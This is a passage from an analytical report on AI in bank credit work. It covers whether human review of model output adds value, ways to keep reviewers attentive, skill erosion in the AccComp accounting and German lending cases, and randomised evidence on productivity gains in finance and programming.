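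Planted test errors are the remedy with the least evidence, and no controlled experiment seems to have tested them on reviewers of AI output. Dell'Acqua's model gives a reason to expect them to work. If 1% of memos contain a real serious error and the bank plants errors in another 2%, the reviewer faces a 3% error rate and has a reason to resume checking, provided that missing a planted error has some consequence. A bank with 2,000 memos a month would plant 40 errors, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. The method would fail if the planted errors were easy to recognise, since reviewers would learn to find only those.

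Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has better support. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it may reduce over-reliance. It may also make people cling to their first answer, which could be why participants in the hotel-review experiment accepted correct advice so rarely. That drawback seems acceptable in high-stakes work with a decent reviewer.

Judging a whole credit memo before seeing the model's draft would mean writing the memo by hand, but recording a provisional view of whether the borrower can repay takes about a minute. The analyst already spends 40 minutes on the notes to the accounts, and could write down that view before opening the model's narrative. The bank would then also have the first judgements it needs to calculate both measures of reliance.

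### Is human review only symbolic?

Critics of human oversight can use this evidence to make a strong case that human approval mostly gives a firm someone to blame. Reviewers failed to correct a biased model's prejudice, overrode good advice to no benefit, and became less careful as the AI improved. *Rise of the Machines* adds a randomised experiment in car lending, in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans that people underwrote.

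The best evidence that human review is more than symbolic comes from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* compares reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewed borrowers got higher interest rates on average, and the size of the reviewers' adjustments helped predict who later defaulted, beyond what the algorithm predicted. If the review were purely symbolic, the adjustments would have had no predictive value. Higher rates can themselves push borrowers into default, but *Second Opinions* concludes that better screening explains the result.

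Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations on trade credit, the time that suppliers give customers to pay. According to Chen and colleagues, credit risk fell further for the lenders with the extra freedom. The difference was largest among clients that were private and had no social media accounts, probably the ones on whom the machine had the least data. Outside finance, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

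Human reviewers also help when conditions no longer resemble the model's training data. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans when the COVID-19 pandemic struck. Defaults on automatically approved loans rose relative to loans that people had reviewed, and lenders that relied only on automation did worse than lenders that also used human review.

In each of these cases, the reviewers either had information that the model lacked or noticed a change that its data did not contain. Human review is therefore worthwhile in some places and close to worthless in others, which undermines the common advice to send complicated cases to people. In *Rise of the Machines*, people matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. The Chinese officers likewise added less value for borrowers who already had loans elsewhere, a complication that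 the model could handle from the data.

Models can easily handle files with many figures, which people find complicated. Instead of escalating complicated files, a better rule escalates cases where the file lacks information, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a trading history, or where the bank's tests included no similar business. It also gives reviewers a way to get the missing information, which in lending usually means phoning the borrower.

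## Organisational learning and the loss of skills

An analyst who phones a borrower about a lawsuit learns something that helps with one loan. It helps with later loans only if the bank passes it on to the other analysts and to the people who maintain the AI tool. A firm learns when a mistake that one person catches changes how everyone works. That requires staff who can still recognise mistakes, and AI can weaken this ability by taking over the work through which people acquired it.

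### From one correction to a changed process

Suppose the memo bank's drafting tool again counts a warehouse sale as ordinary income, and an analyst corrects the figure before the model writes the narrative. This is a near miss, an error that someone caught before it did harm. A bank learns faster from near misses than from bad loans, because near misses are far more common and the bank hears of them the same day. Turning a near miss into an improvement takes five steps.

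| Step | What the bank needs | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Log the error | The source page, the tool's figure, the correction, a reason, and the model and prompt versions | Analysts correct figures in a file that keeps no history, or fear that the log will count against them |
| Find the cause | Many similar cases, and someone with time to read them | The log holds thousands of corrections and no reasons |
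| Change something | Authority over the prompt, process, training or risk tier | The supplier controls the prompt, or nobody owns the process |
| Check the change | Test files with known answers, and the error rate from before the change | Nobody measured the earlier rate |
| Pass it on | A list of the teams and tools that may have the same weakness | Each department keeps its own log |

The redesigned workflow already records every figure that analysts correct, but they correct about 16,000 a month and cannot explain each one. The bank could ask for a reason only when the figure affects the loan decision, and offer a short list of reasons to choose from, such as one-off income, the wrong year, or the wrong company within a group.

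Overriding a model's judgement needs a fuller record. If an analyst rejects the model's assessment of a borrower, the log should state what information the analyst had that the model lacked. The Chinese lender's officers kept notes of this kind, which researchers used to work out when overriding the credit model was worthwhile.

A log of corrections contains only the errors that somebody caught. It will include many misread figures but few omissions, even if omissions do more damage. The bank therefore has to add errors that team leaders find in rechecks, appeals that customers win, and loans that go bad. The consultancy Deloitte also suggests tracking override rates, the quality of staff challenges and how well escalation works. An override rate alone is not very informative, as the European discrimination experiment showed.

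Suppose 300 memos a month in the log involve a one-off sale, and the tool treats the sale as ordinary income in 120 of them. Someone reads 20 of the 120 and finds that the accounts usually list the sale as "other operating income" and explain it several pages later in the notes. The bank has instructed the model to use the main page, so the bank should change the prompt.

The right change depends on the cause. If analysts mostly miss the error late in the day, the bank has to reduce their workload. If only recent recruits miss it, they need training. If the tool keeps failing for one type of business however the bank words the prompt, the bank should stop using it there or move it to a stricter risk tier.

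In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board recommends this kind of root-cause analysis after AI incidents. It also tells firms to treat near misses and unusual behaviour as reasons to reassess their controls, because AI models can deteriorate irregularly. The Board warns that ordinary incident reviews may miss some causes, such as social biases in the training data. For example, each of the bank's refusals might look reasonable by itself, and the bias would appear only when someone compared the tool's descriptions of similar businesses with different owners.

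### Checking that the change worked

The validators rerun their 300 closed files with the new prompt. The tool now misreads a one-off sale in six files, down from 18, but it labels ordinary sales as one-off in eight, up from one. Those new errors make sound borrowers look weak, so the prompt needs more work.

Comparing one month with the next can mislead the bank. Error counts vary by chance, and managers tend to act after an unusually bad month, so the next month will probably look better even if the change did nothing. A safer test would keep the old prompt for a random half of applications for a month, while analysts continue to check every figure. With about 150 relevant memos in each half, 60 errors under the old prompt and 20 under the new one would be too large a difference to blame on chance.

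The tool that drafts annual reviews of existing loans may have the same fault, so its owner needs to know about it. In its draft, the Board also asks firms to use lessons from incidents in staff training and to reassess their assumptions regularly. Once the bank has largely fixed the one-off income error, a course that still focuses on it will lead analysts to check the wrong figures.

Suppliers can block the third step. The Board recommends recording each version of a prompt so that a firm can return to an earlier one. If a supplier manages the prompts and allows little rollback, the firm should secure timely information by contract and add its own controls. The memo bank could report the 120 cases to its supplier and, while it waits, have ordinary software flag any accounts that contain "other operating income".

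Published accounts from banks tend to describe bigger changes than this. The Board's case study follows a global systemically important bank, one whose failure could endanger the wider financial system. The bank began with research and moved to practical uses after about a year. As adoption spread over the next couple of years, it found that having its business units develop AI separately had limits. It then set up a central AI group that reports to the chief executive and applies the same risk and security standards across the bank. The Board calls the result "industry leadership" but gives no error rates, so the case shows that the bank adapted but not how much it gained.

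Some tools make it easier for employees to report errors precisely. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reports that the American bank Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that links its answers to the firm's own documents. An adviser who finds a wrong answer can point to the passage the assistant misread, which is much more useful to the people maintaining it than a complaint that the answer was wrong.

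### The fear of forgetting

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practise because a machine does the work. It threatens the first step of the learning loop, since people cannot log errors they no longer recognise.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms, AI vendors and regulators about "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting", the risk that automation leaves an organisation unable to do its work by hand in a crisis. Of the 342 financial firms that answered, 55% named it as a leading risk, as did 51% of AI vendors and 42% of regulators. Only data privacy and hallucinations ranked higher across all three groups. The figure was 60% among traditional financial institutions, perhaps because they have more manual experience to lose than fintechs do.

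The question combined two concerns, that agents act too fast for people to follow and that staff are losing skills such as assessing a loan, so the answers don't show which one a manager had in mind. The figures also measure only concern, and a firm may be losing a skill without being concerned about it.

### An accounting firm that lost its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe a firm that noticed its loss of skills only when it was too late. AccComp, as they call it, is based in northern Europe, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies. Part of its work is accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. An accountant spreads the cost of each asset over several years, but the tax rules spread it differently, and the gap between the two builds up over time.

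In 2008 AccComp bought specialised accounting software for this task. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method, and the software did the calculations and produced a finished tax report. Unlike generative AI, it did not tend to invent things, and the staff found that it made no mistakes. One accountant with 15 years at the firm said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

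AccComp had taken precautions. The software could display the reasoning behind its calculations, and the firm appointed a "key user", an accountant who attended outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants, who remained legally responsible for the reports, rarely opened the explanations. One recalled paying little attention in the internal training, and another copied the software's suggested replies when the tax agency asked questions.

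In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify its IT, without realising how much the old software did. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax calculations, because the accountants had not known that the old software did this. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to trace and correct the errors.

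The staff then relearned the work by studying old client records and working backwards from the software's spreadsheets to see how it had reached its results. The firm also made training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm withdrew the software.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill by describing two ways to make a hard task easier. People can practise until they are good at it, which takes a long time, or let software do it, which helps at once. As the accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent, so they paid less attention to the work and lost skill, which made the task harder to do without the software. Managers went through a similar process, because good results gave them no reason to insist on training.

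The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Much of it relies on their memories, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Two of the accountants had joined the department around then and had never built up deep knowledge of the task, so part of the reported skill erosion was skill that had never formed. This matters to a bank planning a remedy, because a refresher course may bring back something an analyst once knew but cannot do much for an analyst who never learned it.

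The case also does not show that AccComp was wrong to buy the software. The time saved over seven years may well have outweighed the difficult period that followed. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the company's accounting manager still considers automation highly beneficial and thinks that complacency left his team unprepared.

Unlike AccComp's software, a bank's memo tool makes many mistakes, which gives analysts a reason to keep reading the accounts. That reason will weaken as the tool improves. The best warning sign in the study was an accountant's answer when the head of the accounting unit asked where some figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report. Any manager could check for the same sign.

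### Loan consultants who could not overrule the system

AccComp's staff could have checked their software but stopped doing so, whereas staff at a large banking group that lends in Germany could not check theirs. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 of the group's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at its AI supplier during 2019. The group faced quicker online competitors, high default rates and a shortage of qualified consultants, problems that *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020) had already covered.

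From 2017, an AI system decided on private loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. Consultants entered the customer's details and passed on its decision, which they could not change. Customers who used to wait weeks could now receive the money the same day. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profitability rose.

Experienced consultants felt that the system had deskilled them, and one described feeling like a data entry assistant. Front-desk staff whom the bank moved into the role after brief training were much happier with the system. This move is close to an older meaning of deskilling, a management strategy of dividing up skilled work so that lower-paid staff can do it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term "skill erosion" to distinguish the two meanings.

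Because consultants could not override a decision, the bank had no record of when they disagreed. Some changed the data instead. One explained that the system rejected customers who had lived in Germany for only a short time, and that entering two years instead of one could turn a rejection into an approval. The supplier introduced software to detect such changes and usually tolerated isolated cases. A consultant who had good reason to think the rule was wrong could therefore act on that judgement only by falsifying a record, which the system might later learn from.

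The rule on length of stay came from the system's own learning. After many refugees arrived in 2015, the system detected that recent arrivals defaulted more often, and the supplier's management approved a minimum stay of six months. Because the system learns from repayments, it gets no further information about people it refuses, so the bank's data would not show if recent arrivals later became safer borrowers. The bank could find out by lending small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the rule excludes, or by letting consultants make exceptions and recording how those loans performed.

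The new consultants sometimes could not explain a rejection to a customer. At first they were often afraid that asking questions would make them look incompetent. They asked more once they could contact the supplier by live chat or video without their colleagues knowing. This helped them learn, but it also showed the supplier what the bank's staff did not understand. The bank could ask the supplier for an anonymous monthly summary of the questions.

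One experienced consultant said that newer colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline. That may be true, but the consultant had an interest in believing it, and the researchers studied how people saw their jobs and did not test their skills. The study is much better evidence of how a bank can remove human oversight by design.

### Learning the job when AI does the beginner's work

The memo bank's current analysts learned to read accounts by copying figures from them every day. An analyst who joins after the redesign will check figures that a model has already extracted, and may never write a memo from scratch. In ten years, the bank will need some of those recruits as senior credit officers, who decide the cases analysts escalate.

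Sisodia describes an "AI apprenticeship paradox", in which beginners often gain the most from AI help but traditionally learn by doing the tasks that AI now does. There is some evidence for both points. In a large field study of customer support that Sisodia cites, an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced staff. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues on high-school mathematics, unrestricted access to GPT improved students' results during practice but could lower their later performance without it. A tutor version with safeguards for learning avoided much of the harm.

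Sisodia warns against applying the result uncritically to finance, because school students differ from paid analysts, who see the same kind of document every day for years and have a salary at stake. The mechanism should still carry over to some extent, because an analyst who receives a finished explanation of a borrower's cash flow has not practised working one out. The result also suggests that the design of the tool matters, since the students with the safeguarded tutor were using AI too.

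Beginners may also be losing the jobs in which they would learn. Sisodia cites Stanford research on payroll data, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was more stable. The figure covers the whole economy, so the effect in finance could be larger or smaller. Banks might also keep hiring at the same rate and give juniors harder work. Deloitte considers the long-term effect on junior roles in banks unclear.

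A bank that halves its intake of junior analysts saves money immediately but runs short of experienced reviewers years later, probably under a different manager. It could then hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere, but that becomes expensive if other banks have cut their intakes too.

### Remedies, and which ones anyone has tested

No controlled trials in financial firms seem to have tested ways to preserve skills while staff use AI. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave that question to future research. The evidence for the usual proposals is therefore indirect.

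| Remedy | In the memo bank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI help for learners | Recruits get hints and page references in their first months, but no finished drafts | Tested in school mathematics, where a safeguarded tutor avoided much of the harm |
| Practise without AI | Each analyst writes one memo a month by hand | Untested as prevention, though AccComp's staff regained skills partly by doing the work manually |
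| Rotate staff | Analysts spend a month each year with the senior credit officers | Untested |
| Test the manual fallback | One region works for a day without the tool | Untested as a way of preserving skill |
| Run a structured apprenticeship | Recruits pass unaided stages before they review alone | Proposed by Sisodia, untested |
| Rely on a resident expert | One specialist keeps up the skill and teaches the others | AccComp tried it, and the expert left |

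Practice without AI costs the bank relatively little. A memo takes a full day by hand and half a day with the tool, so writing one manual memo a month takes each analyst an extra half-day. For 50 analysts that is 25 working days, or about $10,000 a month at the rates used earlier, compared with the $400,000 that the bank gains by freeing the other 50 analysts. If the bank picks the applications for manual memos at random and rechecks the results, it also gets a current error rate for unaided work, which it would otherwise lose once everyone uses the tool.

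Nobody knows whether one memo a month is enough. The bank could find out by having half of its analysts practise for a year and the other half not, then asking all of them to assess the same borrowers unaided. With only 25 people in each group, the test would detect only a large difference, so it would be better for several banks to run it together.

A fallback test mainly measures how much work staff can do without the AI, and the memo bank already knows that it could write only half its memos by hand. The test would also show which of the bank's old templates no longer work, and repeating it every year could reveal a decline in skill. AccComp's accountants would probably have passed such a test in 2009 and failed it in 2014, a year before the firm withdrew the software.

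Rotation exposes analysts to difficult cases that they would otherwise pass upwards. It takes up some of the senior officers' time, and it does little to help an analyst who cannot yet read accounts.

Sisodia's apprenticeship has five stages. The learner first does the task without AI, then does it with approved tools, and then inspects an AI output that contains planted errors. The learner next explains the reasoning without help, either aloud or under time pressure, and later applies it to an unfamiliar company. Sisodia designed the method for education and does not claim that it works better than others. Its most useful feature for a bank is that it tests what people can do unaided, whereas the quality of an analyst's assisted memos may depend more on the tool than on the analyst.

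AccComp's solution was to rely less on team leaders, who had previously told others what was right. After the firm relearned the work, it wanted the know-how to come from within each team, with the leader as a last resort. This makes a team less vulnerable to one resignation, but only while several members still do enough of the task to know it.

### Skills that a firm can let go

Many skills are not worth preserving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that firms have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and that practising them takes time from learning something more useful. Drivers of automatic cars manage well without knowing how to change gear. At the German lender, managers blamed high default rates partly on consultants' inconsistent judgements, so letting the consultants keep their authority over small loans might have left the problem in place. The consultants also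 gained new work, such as helping customers combine expensive debts that the system had found at other lenders.

According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, skill erosion becomes a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in. The memo bank can use this test to decide which skills its analysts need to keep. They can stop typing figures into tables and filling in loan agreements, because they can check both against a document without being quick at either. They still have to know what an unusual ratio implies and how to find bad news in the notes to the accounts, because they sign the decision and the tool may miss both.

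A firm can easily misjudge which skill it is giving up. The memo bank's analysts used to read the accounts while copying figures from them, a task that looked like typing, so the bank had to schedule that reading separately.

A tool's reliability is a reason to let a skill go, but AccComp's software was reliable and the firm still lost it when managers decided to standardise their systems. A bank also has to consider how it might lose the tool and how long a replacement would take. If it could switch to another supplier's model within hours, it would have less need of analysts who can write memos without a model, but it would still need people who can judge the new model's memos.

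## Measured productivity gains in financial work

A bank has to measure output to find out whether analysts who can still judge a memo get through more work with AI. The most reliable measurements come from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory experiments, which give recruited participants set tasks, from field experiments in people's real jobs. Field experiments are closer to ordinary work but make it harder to isolate a cause.

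Few trials have taken place inside financial firms, and there seems to be no published trial that measures how generative AI affects the output of insurance underwriters or compliance staff. The evidence is better for reading documents, answering calls, bookkeeping and programming.

### Reading and data analysis at central banks

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its staff. Each employee chose a reading task or a data task and did a short assessment without AI. A random draw then determined who could use a web application that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

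In the reading task, which resembled a credit analyst's work, participants answered questions about an insurer's report on its solvency and finances. Those with AI took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave the AI group's answers 2.21 points, compared with 1.89 for the other group, a gain of 17%. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and first scores reduced the gain to 0.23 points, or about 12%.

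On the data task, an analysis of a large insurance dataset, AI made the answers worse. Participants with AI scored 32.3 out of 40 and saved no significant time, while those who used Excel without AI scored 36.5. The Excel group was already close to full marks with a familiar tool, which left little for AI to improve.

Results on the reading task also varied by question. The AI group did well when the answer was in one section of the report, and worse when a good answer needed information from throughout the report. Recognising the memo bank's warehouse sale as a one-off also requires combining information from different pages.

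The trial was small, with an average of 36 people in each of its four groups. All were volunteers, and they timed themselves. The reading task also had a 60-minute limit, which may have hidden how long the slowest people would have taken.

Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, report a similar experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia. Randomly assigned access to generative AI greatly improved the quality and speed of most participants' work. The AI helped more with non-routine tasks than with routine ones, yet people in routine jobs had the larger individual gains. This mismatch suggests that the bank should reassign tasks among its workers, which raised output by 7.3% in a simulation. That figure is the closest these studies come to estimating the gain from redesigning jobs, but nobody has tried the new assignment.

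### Customer calls

The best-known field study of generative AI at work, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports that their productivity rose 15% on average. According to a 2026 online assessment, the study's working paper had put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. Experienced agents sped up very little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

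*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in customer service on Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce platform. Agents with an AI assistant replied faster and contributed more to each conversation, so customers had to contribute less. The tool helped weaker agents, but top performers had trouble with it, and over-reliance does not seem to explain why. The paper advises firms to check whether the tool disrupts agents' attention and to let the best agents decide when to use it.

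The most informative study inside a financial firm concerns AI that the call agents did not use themselves. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) covers 147 agents at a large European asset manager, who handled 187,839 calls between February and December 2023. Each agent met with a trainer about once a fortnight, and trainers originally picked three calls per agent to discuss. In May and July 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive data on all their agents' calls from software that labelled topics, speaking time and communication style. The software was not generative, and trainers decided what to pass on to agents.

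Handling time fell by about a minute per call, or roughly 10%, compared with agents whose trainers did not have the data. It fell by 17% among newer agents, who put customers on hold less, and by 7% among longer-serving agents, who used fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the increase was barely distinguishable from chance. Incoming calls went to agents at random, so easier calls cannot explain the result. However, only two teams received the data, so anything else that changed in those teams at the same time would look like an effect of the software.

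The average number of calls per day did not rise, because agents cannot make customers ring. They did handle more calls on busy days.

Bank of America (2026) reports a saving of almost the same size, nearly a minute per call, from EricaAssist, an AI agent that gives guidance during calls to more than 18,000 customer service representatives. The figure comes from a company announcement, and Sisodia treats such announcements as evidence of what a bank has deployed, but not as independent evidence of what the deployment achieved.

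### Accountants and advisers

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied 79 small and mid-sized firms through a supplier of AI-based accounting software. The firms that used AI increased their weekly client support by 55%, and their accountants moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks. These firms also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025). The researchers count more detailed ledgers as better reporting, but a detailed ledger can still have entries in the wrong categories.

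The firms chose whether to use AI, so good management might explain both early adoption and faster closing of the books. Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this in *Human + AI in Accounting*, the registration of their follow-up experiment, in which they plan to assign AI at random to some of about 300 accountants. Their survey of 277 accountants has a similar weakness because almost all the respondents used the supplier's software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Even so, MIT Sloan reports that only about 10% of them used AI in their daily routines.

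The evidence on financial advice is weaker still. The AI company Astraeus and the consultancy Pirker Partners examined the regulatory filings of 6,384 American investment advisory firms and found higher adviser productivity at those that disclosed meaningful use of AI, according to Wealth Professional's *AI adoption at US wealth firms lifts productivity without cutting jobs* (2026). This may be because larger or faster-growing firms are more likely to buy AI. Astraeus also sells AI, so it has an interest in the result. Advisers surveyed by Morningstar valued AI mostly for saving time and keeping them organised, and much less for the core work of giving advice. They rated automatic note-taking especially highly.

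### Code

Banks employ many programmers, and productivity has been measured for longer in programming than in other work. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (2024), by Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, studied Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. In September 2023 Ant gave some of its programming teams CodeFuse, a language model for writing code. The researchers paired programmers who used it with similar ones in teams that did not know about it. Users produced 55% more lines of code, and the model wrote about a third of the increase.

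The gain was statistically significant mainly among junior staff. Senior programmers accepted the model's suggestions at the same rate as juniors but asked for them less often. The estimate covers only the six weeks after launch, as Gambacorta shows in a later presentation. The study also compared people who chose to use the tool with people who could not use it, so some of the 55% gain may reflect the users' enthusiasm.

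Lines of code are a poor measure of output because a model can write ten lines where a careful programmer writes four. Merged pull requests, changes that a colleague has reviewed and accepted, are a somewhat better measure, although a programmer can raise the count by splitting one change into three. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that three randomised trials with 4,867 engineers found 26% more merged pull requests among engineers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

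These results come from tools that are now several generations old. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews later data, including records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026, collected by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Because the figures are trends rather than trial results, other changes in the teams' work could explain part of them. Still, a bank that counts only finished code would record the gain and miss the extra work for reviewers.

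### Who gains most

In most of these studies, weaker and newer staff gained the most. At the Central Bank of Ireland, people who scored in the bottom half on the first assessment went from 1.38 points to 2.12 with AI. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. In the top half, scores fell on the second, harder task, to 2.28 with AI and 2.05 without. If the two halves were about the same size, the averages imply that AI added roughly 0.4 points for the weaker half and 0.2 for the stronger. In Slovakia, less skilled staff gained mainly in quality and more skilled staff in speed.

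How evenly workers benefit depends on how the firm introduces the tool. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AI narrows the gap between workers when an experiment assigns the tasks and gives everyone the same access. When people choose whether and how to use it, the advantage shifts to those who already have good judgement. A bank that builds a drafting tool into every analyst's process should therefore expect a more even gain than one that only hands out licences.

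*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* suggests what that judgement consists of. People who studied a technical subject with a language model did better on average than those who used traditional materials, but the gains varied widely. Skill in drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the spread of results, so a standard procedure may partly make up for missing skill. The people who verified well may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that a course in verification would produce the same gains.

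### Why staff misjudge the time they save

The simplest way to measure productivity is to ask people how much time AI saves them. Workers in a European Central Bank survey reported saving an average of three hours a week, and those who write or debug code reported saving almost eight, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which also uses survey data, reports a 3.8% reduction in working time among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of them had saved almost nothing, while a small group reported savings above 20%, and a few people's work took longer.

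Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such impressions against measurements in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, in software projects the developers had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it.

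The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine learning researchers also predicted large savings. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but logged them task by task. Screen recordings let the researchers see how the developers had worked. The developers were thus much more accurate about a task they had just finished than about the overall effect of AI.

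*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a similar error on short, simple tasks. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds, but it took 86. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that people confuse less effort with less time. An analyst who waits for a draft and then skims it may sincerely report that the work went faster because it took less effort.

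The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, and its February 2026 progress report concludes that recent models do speed developers up.

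METR considers its numbers unreliable because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, probably the ones where it helps most. Others ran several agents at once and could not tell how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

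A bank faces the same problem once a tool is popular, so it should set up its comparison group before the rollout. It can also use systems that record when an analyst opens and finishes a memo to measure how long the work takes. Those records can overstate the time spent on a memo, because the analyst may work on another file while the model drafts.

Payroll records don't depend on workers' memories, but they measure pay and hours, not time saved. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish employment data for 7,000 workplaces, in occupations that include accountants and financial advisers. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that they found modest productivity gains from chatbots and almost no change in pay or hours. Unchanged hours don't rule out a real time saving, because someone who finishes a report an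 hour early usually stays until the end of the day. The study covers chatbots and predates the widespread use of agents.

### What would isolate training, redesign or oversight

Most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who do not, but the difference they measure often reflects slightly more than access to the technology. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that participants typically do narrow, well-defined tasks, are prompted to use AI and often receive some training. A gain of 17% may therefore be partly due to the training, and an ordinary rollout without it could yield less.

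A trial that isolates a complementary investment has to give the same AI to everyone and vary only the investment.

| What everyone has | What only one group gets | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The current process | An AI tool | Access |
| The current process | An AI tool and training | Access and training together |
| An AI tool | Training | Training |
| An AI tool and training | A new workflow | Redesign, for staff who have AI |
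| The same tool, training and workflow | More time to review, or planted errors | Oversight |

BBVA, a Spanish bank, is running a randomized trial of generative AI training. According to its registration, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026), the trial involves more than 700 relationship managers in about 300 branches in Spain and Mexico. All of them keep the bank's AI tools, and managers in a randomly chosen half of the branches get about three hours of training built around their daily work. The training is assigned by branch because colleagues who sit together would pass the lessons on. The bank's own systems will provide data on client contacts, time spent preparing risk profiles, sales, customer satisfaction and other outcomes. The control branches get the training about six months later.

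The trial has no results yet, and it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. If managers' performance scores typically varied by 20% around the average, training would have to raise the average by nearly 5% for the trial to detect it reliably. Three hours of training might well have a smaller effect and still be worth the cost.

Two registered trials at a commercial bank in Uganda, apparently the same bank in both, test other combinations. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South* (Castro, 2026) gives 40 of 80 branches a credit-assessment tool together with training, and will track loan officers' productivity and how their loans perform. That design cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The companion trial, *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026), gives 40 branches the tool and standard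 training, and half of them also get a colleague assigned to encourage others and solve their problems. Comparing the two halves will isolate the effect of that support, but with 20 branches on each side, the trial will probably detect only a large effect.

The start-up experiment had the right structure for testing workflow redesign, because both groups had the same tools and technical training. So did the paired exercise at Gap Inc., where everyone had Copilot. Farach and colleagues found that pairs given a prescribed method scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, against 15.6 for the others. Of the 97 pairs with that method, 26 produced no document, compared with four of the 97 others. The grading model favoured long documents, which explains about a third of the gap in scores, and the two groups worked at different times of day. Even so, the trial is a useful warning that a new workflow can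 make staff less productive than leaving them alone.

*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* registers a trial inside one large enterprise that compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and standard Copilot. The trial will provide some evidence on who should design agents. No published trial in a financial firm seems to have varied human oversight and measured the effect on output. A bank could run one by giving some reviewers 20 minutes per memo and others 80. It would have to count only sound memos as output, because careful review reduces the number of memos completed per day.

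If everyone in a trial gets AI, the trial cannot show whether a redesign needed AI at all. To find that out, a bank needs four groups. Suppose the memo bank ran such a trial and counted the sound memos each analyst completed in a week.

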